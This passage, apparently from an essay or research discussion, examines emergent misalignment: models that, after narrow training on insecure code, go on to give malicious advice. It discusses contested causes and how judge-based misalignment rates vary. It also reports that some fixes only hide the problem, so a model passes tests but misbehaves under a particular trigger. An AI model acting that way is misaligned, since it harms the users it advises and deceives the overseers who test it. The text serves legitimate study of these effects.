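A programmer who spends a month writing insecure code on request does not normally start giving malicious advice to strangers, although a bad environment can corrupt people's values too. If narrow training on insecure code can make a model give such advice, the link between its concepts and its conduct is weaker than in most people, however human-like the concepts are.

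The grouping of vices could explain which behavior spreads, and the weak link could explain why so little training starts it, but neither explanation is established. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, with candidates including a persona, the intention implied by the data, and features of the training process. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that this rate doesn't separate misconduct from a general loss of ability. Some treatments only hide the problem, so a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

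On any of these explanations, a model before and after harmful training is a real case of agents P and Q. The two versions start from the same representations and seem to keep much of that structure, but they choose differently in situations that neither kind of training covered. Researchers could test whether the spread itself is human-like by describing someone who gives reckless financial advice and asking people how likely that person is to lie to a friend, neglect a patient or serve ugly food. They could then compare the answers with how much each behavior increases in a model trained on the same advice.
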